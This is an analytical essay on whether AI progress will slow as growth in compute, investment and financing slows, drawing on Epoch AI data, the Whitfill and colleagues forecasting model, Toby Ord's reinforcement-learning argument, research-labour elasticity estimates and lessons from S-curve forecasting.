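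Epoch AI's total, in the third row, has grown faster because its period includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will slow towards that rate.

The largest data centre's computing power can grow faster than the world's total because it is only a small share of that total. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. At the end of 2024 the largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and a year later the largest had 470,000. Over the same year the world total tripled to about 20 million, so the largest site's share rose from about 1.5% to 2.3%. That share could keep rising for many years before the world's supply became a limit.

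The electrical capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power has grown faster, by an extra factor of about 1.4 a year, which matches the 40% annual improvement in energy efficiency.

Construction plans suggest that the computing power of the largest site will grow more slowly for a while. In Epoch AI's June 2026 list of known projects, xAI's Colossus 2 reaches 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, and no other site exceeds that until October 2027, when a Google site reaches 2 million. The past trend would give about 4 million by then. Meta plans to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, when the trend would give about 5 million. The list may leave out projects that companies have not announced, and the total across all sites can keep growing even when the largest site does not.

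### Paying for it

Money was unlikely to limit AI developers when a model cost a few million dollars to train, but AI companies and their suppliers now need hundreds of billions a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and computing equipment was 1.4% of US GDP, twice its earlier share.

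Most of the money has come from five companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI compared their capital spending with their operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests. Since 2023, capital spending has grown by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. If these trends continue, the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was about to, while Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in late 2027 and Microsoft in 2028.

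Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 30% in the 12 months to March 2026, but capital spending left it with $1.2 billion, down from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

A company that passes this point can keep investing only by using its savings, borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder. All five companies are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. But lenders and shareholders now have more say in how fast the companies expand.

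Financial analysts expect capital spending to level off. The average forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If spending is flat and computing power per dollar keeps improving by about 30% a year, the computing power that companies add each year would grow by only 30%, compared with 150% now. If spending instead kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030.

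These forecasts for 2028 and later deserve little weight by themselves, because analysts raised even their forecast for 2026 from about $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July of that year. But $6.5 trillion would be more than 5% of the world economy, so spending growth will almost certainly slow at some point unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### The argument from longer lead times

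Epoch AI's essay on lead times argues that growth in compute will slow even if investors have the money. Investors don't know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They will probably fund smaller steps and check the returns after each one. But the steps take longer as they get larger, because a company that could once rent its chips now has to build data centres, and later power plants and chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

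The delays add up because each increase in compute has to wait for the one before. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI wrote the essay, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. Five 2.2-fold increases would bring it to about $770 billion. Each is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each lengthens the lead time by four months. The five increases would take an extra 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or five years in total. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030.

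The size of the delay is uncertain. Epoch AI also mentions delays of eight months, and possibly only four, for each tenfold increase, which would total about 40 and 20 months by the same calculation.

So far, spending has not slowed as the argument predicts. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. But both companies could grow this fast partly because they started with a small share of the world's computing power. Together they had 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, they would need all the world's computing power between mid-2029 and early 2030. Before then, they would have to slow down or the whole industry would have to grow faster. To keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double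 its spending every year, starting from around a trillion dollars.

Computing power would keep growing, but more slowly. Even if spending stayed constant, companies would add chips to those they already have, and each new generation would be better than the last.

### Revenue, borrowing and efficiency

The main reply is that revenue is growing too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion.

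In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction programme, and investors have since committed nearly that much in loans. About $34.5 billion pays for Google chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Lenders arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue jumped, which is evidence that investors do not always wait to see returns.

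The lenders wanted protection, so Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stops paying. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed loans, partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Google gave similar support for the data centres.

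Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for Anthropic, but its case is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Nearly $50 billion is a small part of one year's spending, and the loans depended on large suppliers with strong finances. If AI revenue fell, Broadcom and Google would have to pay on their guarantees just as demand for their own products dropped. Smaller companies may already be short of money. In a report on a discussion with executives of three firms that rent out AI chips, The Information called capital the main bottleneck.

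Using chips more efficiently also helps. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Raw computing power counts only arithmetic, but how fast a model runs also depends on memory and the connections between chips, which Epoch AI's new index includes. Some of the extra spending on memory has therefore probably let each chip do more useful work.

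If companies can serve their customers with fewer chips, they can use the rest for training and experiments, and they earn more from each dollar they spend on equipment. This could postpone a slowdown by making further investment profitable. But the index covers running models, not training them, and one year of data can't show how long such gains will last. One earlier source of efficiency, using less precise numbers, is almost exhausted because chips have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can't go much lower.

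## How much AI progress slows when computing power grows more slowly

Shortages of memory, money or electricity could slow the growth of computing power before 2030. Better algorithms might make up for the missing hardware, but researchers also need computers to find better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines these two effects in a simple model, in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI systems' time horizons.

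Growth rates in this model are logarithmic, so compute that doubles every year grows half as fast as compute that quadruples every year.

### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations. In the first, a system's time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A·C)

The other describes research. The speed at which A improves depends on experiment compute E:

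increase in A per year ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Because β is positive, each percentage gain takes more experiments than the one before. The exponent λ determines how much progress extra experiments bring. The equation does not include the number of researchers.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If algorithms improve unusually fast for a while, A^β outgrows E^λ, so the ratio falls and progress slows down again. The reverse happens if they improve unusually slowly. The growth rate settles where β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E, so algorithms end up growing λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. While compute grows as quickly as it does now, half of any deviation from this rate disappears within months.

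If developers also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, then

growth rate of Y = ε·(1 + λ/β)·growth rate of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. A slowdown in compute therefore does damage twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. With the value of 0.95 for λ/β that the paper takes from earlier work on OpenAI, the two losses are about equal.

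From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew exponentially at fairly steady rates, which could hardly have happened if ε had been changing much. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the time horizon is a power of effective compute. They assume that this relationship will continue, though the equations don't require ε to stay constant.

A one-hour horizon must double 7.4 times to reach one working month, or about 167 hours. The horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace 7.4 doublings take 52 months. If compute grows half as fast from the start, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to 103 months.

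A slowdown would more likely come partway through. Suppose it comes after three years, when the horizon has reached 35 hours. The last 2.2 doublings to a one-month horizon then take 31 months instead of 16, a delay of about 16 months. The system reaches a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) 41 months late, because more of the doublings come after the slowdown.

### A test on two families of models

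If the horizon is a power of effective compute, models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line in a plot of log horizon against log training compute. The slope should be the same for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each include several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally would, and inferred horizons for the Qwen models from benchmark scores.

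A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, explaining 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The data covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute. However, the points levelled off at the top of that range, which is the part most relevant to forecasting because future models will have more compute than these.

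The levelling off may come from the choice of models. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models got larger. Among the models behind METR's trend, that ratio has probably stayed closer to constant. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to replace each model's compute with the smaller amount a well-proportioned model would have needed to reach the same loss. The share of variation explained rose to 95%, though the line still bent slightly. They don't regard the test as decisive, since it covers only two model families. Neither consists of reasoning models, which have produced most of the progress since.

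The same slope gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, because any growth in the horizon that training compute doesn't explain must come from better algorithms. The result is about 3.5-fold a year, close to earlier estimates, but the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### The forecast for OpenAI

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at the rate projected for 2029–30, and that the price of computation would keep falling at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028, and then more slowly.

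| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

The delay is longer at 80% success because a system's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon has more left to grow when the slowdown begins, so more of its growth happens at the slower pace.

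The last row comes from a version of the model in which the line bends as much as it did in the Llama and Qwen data, so each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the one before. The bend is too slight to establish with 30 data points, but it adds five years to the delay for a one-week task. The dates are therefore much less certain than the general claim that slower compute growth means slower progress. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

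### What has happened since

Since the forecast appeared in November 2025, time horizons have risen well above the trend of doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* more cautiously estimates tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

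In METR's revised figures, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of one hour. If the best horizon had doubled every seven months from then, it would have been under four hours in March 2026. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested that month reached at least 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so time horizons can't yet show whether progress has slowed since then.

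Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have not reached a ceiling in the same way. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later.

Meanwhile, the growth of AI chip sales had slowed from about sixfold a year to 2.5-fold, roughly half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon still doubled about twice as often as before, whereas it would have doubled half as often if AI progress simply followed world chip sales.

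The compute in the model is what one developer uses for research and training, so this does not refute it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 while growth in world sales slowed, because OpenAI was taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation as in 2025, OpenAI's computing power would roughly quadruple again.

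OpenAI's research compute has probably grown somewhat more slowly than its total compute. Research and training used about half of the company's compute in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024. Total compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025. If the 2024 share was two thirds, research compute grew about 3.4-fold. But no slowdown comparable to the one Whitfill and colleagues project for 2028 has happened yet, so their central claim remains untested.

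Their dates have fared worse. From 16 hours in March 2026, a system needs only 3.4 more doublings to reach a working month. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that would happen in early 2028, about when the projected slowdown begins. Even if the pace had halved in March 2026, it would happen in early 2030, three years before the forecast date of 2033. The measurement is rough and METR's tasks are mostly software, but the 16-hour figure would have to be far too high for the 2033 date to be right.

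The acceleration also weakens the evidence that ε is constant. Whitfill and colleagues based that conclusion on horizons and compute both having grown at constant rates, but horizon growth then sped up while OpenAI's compute kept growing at about the same rate. Something other than total compute must have contributed, and it could stop contributing before compute growth slows.

### Why Toby Ord expects slowing from 2027

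The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that the extra contribution came largely from reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models. Reinforcement learning at first used such a small share of training compute that developers could scale it up enormously without many more chips. If it uses 1% of the compute in a training run, a developer can multiply that amount by ten and raise the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

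In February 2026 Ord estimated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as the earlier stage of training on text. He thought companies could then manage another tenfold increase, since they had already made a similar jump with GPT-4.5. He therefore expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". As a rough guide, he suggested that scaling might matter about half as much from then on.

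Ord gives two reasons why benchmarks may hide the slowdown at first. Developers can raise scores by letting a model work longer on each task. This quickly gets expensive, but the expense doesn't show up in benchmarks that ignore cost. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks whose answers can be checked, which are the tasks where reinforcement learning works best, so people who use AI for other work might notice the slowdown first.

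Ord's prediction doesn't depend on a shortage of chips. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* makes a similar prediction for the same reason, and expects growth to return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. Ord acknowledges that his forecast could fail if developers find another method that starts small and scales well. Reinforcement learning was such a method, and people who expected slower progress just before it arrived were wrong. The ECI stayed on its trend through September 2026, which fits Ord's forecast but hardly supports it, since he expected little slowing that year.

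One reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, accepts that investment may level off but argues that progress would continue. Each year, algorithms improve about threefold and hardware gives about 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, so effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

The argument assumes that algorithmic progress continues whatever happens to compute, whereas Whitfill and colleagues assume that it slows when compute grows more slowly. Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithms have been improving threefold, and spending on compute then stops growing. A seven-month doubling time for the horizon lengthens to 12 months if algorithms keep improving at the same rate, and to 29 months if their progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

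### Do researchers need more compute or more people?

The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute determines how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. Researchers can sometimes use less compute by designing a better experiment or dropping a weak idea before testing it. But if the elasticity is below 1, the amount of compute eventually limits research output, no matter how many researchers there are.

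Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and give 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For each they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the price of computation and the amount of research compute. If companies choose the cheapest mix of people and machines, the elasticity shows up in how they respond to prices:

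ln(research compute per employee) = σ·ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, so people and compute look like good substitutes.

Raw compute may be the wrong measure if researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, because those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of such experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute of a leading training run. Their estimate of σ was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

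The same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company that keeps the same staff buys 380 times as much. The elasticity is 2.58, which is a large response to a price change. But if the company's leading model has also become 380 times larger, the company can run exactly as many full-size experiments as before, and each costs 38 times as much relative to wages. Its staff have not replaced any of these experiments despite the higher cost, so the elasticity is zero.

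Other choices of data mostly leave the disagreement in place:

| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate below 1, so even the finding that raw compute and labour are substitutes is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test.

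If the version with raw compute described research correctly, adding the size of the leading models to the equation should barely change σ. Instead, it moves the estimate from 2.58 to about zero, which is a reason to doubt that version. The version with experiments has weaker data, however. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate from this version could be badly wrong if it did.

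Even that one ratio is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, with the other 90% going to experiments and other runs. The two sources' ratios of research to training differ by a factor of about 27, though the sources may count different things as research.

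A better answer needs data from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly assign more staff to some teams and more compute to others. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

It would also help to know how well small experiments predict what works in large models. If researchers could always test ideas at a thousandth of full size, they could run a thousand times as many tests on the same machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-size models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the most valuable improvements therefore seem to help mainly at large scale, so small tests could miss them. This evidence is a reason to give the complementary case somewhat more weight,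 but it isn't conclusive.

### AI systems as researchers

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model. Research effort becomes a product of labour and compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and about two thirds of the weight on labour. Halving the growth rate of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute.

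AI systems that do research could make effective labour grow much faster. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the paper's figures imply that effective labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep the horizon growing at the old pace. That is a large increase for a company that hires people, but it might be possible for one that can run more copies of a model. If the elasticity is close to zero, however, extra labour could not make up for the slower growth in compute.

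Use of AI in research is growing much faster than 6.7-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. OpenAI had said in July that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started below 1% and can't keep growing this fast for long. The agents also run on chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments, which may worsen the shortage of experiment compute.

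Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration with no growth in compute or staff. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

1. The percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. This is about 1, because both have been growing roughly threefold a year.
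2. The number of ECI points that come from a given improvement in algorithms. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, so one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute.
3. The percentage by which one more ECI point raises research effort.

The last number has to be at least 15%. At 15%, one point brings 15% more research effort, which improves algorithms by 15%, enough for the next point.

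Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Evidence from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. By 2026, staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, less than the required 15%. Meeting that threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain in research productivity over the same 16 points.

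The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one part of research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only about 2 to 4% per point over the same range. However, the figure seems to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

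The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research effort at 1, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. A return of 1.2 would lower the threshold to about 13% per point, and a return of 1.9 would lower it to about 8%, below the figure of 9%. So the conclusion that AI research isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration depends partly on the return to research effort, which nobody knows well.

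Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems did all AI research, returns stayed at 1.2 to 1.9 and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They find the evidence on compute mixed. The available data suggest that software alone can't produce this speedup if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody has established whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models automated research on a fixed stock of chips but counts only the chips that run the AI researchers. It notes that experiments could be the bottleneck but leaves the compute they need to later work.

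AI systems could soften a slowdown without starting an intelligence explosion. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, but AI assistance keeps algorithms improving threefold a year. The horizon's doubling time would then lengthen from 7 months to about 10, compared with 14 in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year to fully offset the slower growth in compute.

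Even a real acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of AI research than with others, especially parts where a quick test shows whether a change worked. For example, if code uses half of a chip's capacity, AI engineers can at most double its speed. After that, progress depends on the parts where AI helps less, as with the slow step in Amdahl's law. Progress would speed up and then slow down, and someone who measured it during the fast period would conclude too early that compute no longer mattered.

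Some steps are also hard to speed up by adding researchers. A large training run can last three months or more, and until it ends nobody knows exactly how good the model will be. Developers can partly get around this by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of starting again, or by finding ways to train faster. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either approach can help.

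## Whether a coming plateau can be seen in past data

Nobody knows how strongly AI research depends on compute, so a forecaster might ignore the inputs and look for a coming plateau in past performance data. The usual tool is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. But the early part of the curve looks almost the same whether the ceiling is low or high.

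### Fitting an S-curve

The formula for a logistic curve is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and m is the midpoint, the time at which y reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the curve is very close to

y ≈ K·e^(−rm)·e^(rt)

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and midpoint m is approximately the exponential K·e^(−rm)·e^(rt). K and m appear only in the product K·e^(−rm), which stays the same if K doubles and the midpoint moves one doubling time later. The growth rate and this product can therefore be estimated from early data, but the ceiling cannot.

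Suppose two technologies both double in performance every year at first, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so they reach half their ceilings 3.3 years apart.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 12% |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 35% |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 65% |

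At level 1 the difference is smaller than the error in most measurements of technology. By year 4 it is 12%, but a forecaster who doesn't know the initial growth rate exactly could mistake this for slightly slower growth. By the time the difference is obvious, the technology with the lower ceiling is close to its midpoint, which it reaches at 6.6 years.

Watching the growth rate helps only a little in predicting a plateau. On a logistic curve, the growth rate is r(1 − y/K), where r is the initial rate and K is the ceiling, so it falls steadily as y rises. If the rate has fallen by 10% when y reaches 10, the ceiling is 100. If it has fallen by 5%, the ceiling is 200, and if it hasn't fallen, there is no ceiling. Few growth rates in technology are known that precisely. For example, the two estimates of how fast AI time horizons have grown since 2024 differ by about 20%.

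### What epidemics show about turning points

Epidemiologists faced this problem in 2020 with new data every day. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the spread of COVID-19 in Spain under lockdown. In their model, healthy people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Each infected person infects β others per day at first, and infected people recover or die at a rate d. The lockdown eventually makes the epidemic shrink only if

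β·p/(p + q) < d

If a lockdown is too weak to bring an epidemic to a peak, growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. The curve bends whether or not the lockdown is strong enough, so the bend doesn't show that a peak is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish cases up to 29 March. It matched the past well, but gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Its 95% range ran from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The peak doesn't refute the forecast, because the rules had changed and events with a 26% chance happen often. A workaround can spoil a technology forecast in the same way, by changing the conditions that produced the past data.

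Even perfect data would not have shown reliably whether a plateau was coming. Castro and colleagues also simulated an epidemic with no measurement error, choosing rates at which confinement would fail. By their formula, cases would double every 1.7 days at first and every 31 days in the long run. When they fitted the model to the growth phase, a wide range of paths remained possible, and the estimated chance of bringing the epidemic under control was 3%. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

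Even a turning point that has already happened takes time to recognise. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect its three turning points only 5 to 10 days after they occurred. The last turning point came on 24 May. The estimated ceiling for that phase was 223 cases with data up to 25 May, rose to 271 with four more days of data, and then settled at about 249.

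Knowledge from outside the data can narrow the possibilities. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika outbreak settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and they become scarce in Brazil from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before then. When the researchers fixed a date for it in advance, the estimates were better the closer that date was to the true one. Similarly, a chip designer who knew how much heat air cooling could remove knew something about future clock speeds that nobody could have learned from past clock speeds alone.

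### Limits that differ between firms

In technology, people may also stop improving something because they believe it has reached its limit. Clayton Christensen studied this in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), a history of components in the disk-drive industry. One component was the head, which reads and writes data on the disk. Manufacturers had long made heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. The expected replacement was the thin-film head, made with methods similar to those used for chips.

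IBM began selling drives with thin-film heads in 1979. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept using ferrite heads for years longer and raised their performance far beyond the level IBM had reached when it abandoned them. The firms that switched components early gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones.

Christensen found that components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. He concluded that a technology may stop improving because people forecast that it is mature. If engineers expect a limit and move to something else, the old technology stops improving and the forecast seems correct. Someone who sees a curve flatten should therefore check whether engineers have stopped working on the technology.

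### Long flat stretches followed by jumps

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve more broadly in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), tracing the performance of 14 technologies in four markets, including computer monitors and printers. Technologies typically went through long periods without improvement, followed by sharp jumps, which contradicted the idea of a single S-curve. McNerney and colleagues' model of interacting components produces much the same pattern.

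Sood and Tellis give the example of gas-discharge lighting, which stagnated for many years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put it ahead again. Liquid-crystal monitors overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001. A forecaster who called a plateau while performance was flat, or declared a winner when one technology first overtook the other, would have been wrong.

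Later, Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, compared ways of forecasting such records. They collected data on 25 technologies in six markets, with one measure of performance for each market, such as lumens per watt for lighting. They hid the last five years of each record and tried to predict them from the earlier years. Their own model, called "step and wait", estimates the size of the next jump and the time until it comes, using the technology's past jumps and those of other technologies. These are the median errors, calculated from logarithms of performance:

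| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Step and wait | 0.20 |
| No change for five years | 0.24 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 |
| Gompertz curve (another S-curve) | 0.31 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 |

Assuming no change did slightly better than fitting an S-curve and much better than extrapolating exponential growth. With 25 technologies, the difference between 0.24 and 0.27 is too small to mean much, but the results suggest that fitting an S-curve added little or nothing over five years.

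Adding information such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies cut the step-and-wait model's error to 0.13, but the model still predicted light-emitting diodes badly, with an error of 1.39. The seven alternatives that used the same kind of information all had errors of at least 1.13 for these diodes. So the model is better at describing how such technologies usually behave than at predicting a particular large jump. Sood and colleagues designed the model they tested, so an independent test would be more convincing.

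The average wait between improvements helps show whether a pause is unusual. The estimated wait was 1.25 years for magnetic storage, 3.3 for liquid-crystal monitors, 14 for gas-discharge lighting and almost 20 for incandescent lamps. Four years without progress would be unusual in magnetic storage but normal in lighting.

The records probably exaggerate how flat progress was, because they include only products on sale and only one feature of each. A monitor could become thinner or cheaper without any change in the data. AI developers release new models every few months and report results on many tests, so a pause of several years would be much more surprising in AI than in lighting.

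### When the test runs out of room

AI has a different measurement problem. Scores on a test can flatten because the system already answers nearly all of its questions. Suppose a system's odds of answering a typical question correctly triple every year, starting from even odds:

| Year | Odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 |
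| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 |

The test score follows an S-curve even though the system improves by the same factor every year. The curve levels off because the test's maximum score is 100%, so fitting a logistic curve to the scores would not show how good the system can become.

Converting scores back to odds removes this effect, but only until scores are so high that luck can change the odds substantially. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 98.8% means 6 wrong answers, or odds of about 82 to 1. Luck could easily make that 4 or 8 wrong answers, and the odds would then be 124 to 1 or about 62 to 1.

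Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular exam-style test, contained errors. A system that answered every question correctly would lose points wherever the answer key was wrong. When leading models get stuck a few points below 100%, most of the points they still lose may be due to errors in the test.

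Time horizons have no built-in maximum, but the tests used to estimate them do. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours, and the odds of success halve whenever tasks become twice as long. A system that completes 8 out of 10 of the 16-hour tasks has odds of 4 to 1, so its estimated horizon, the length at which its odds would be even, is 64 hours. If it completes 9 out of 10, the estimate is 144 hours. If it completes all 10, these tasks set no upper limit on its horizon.

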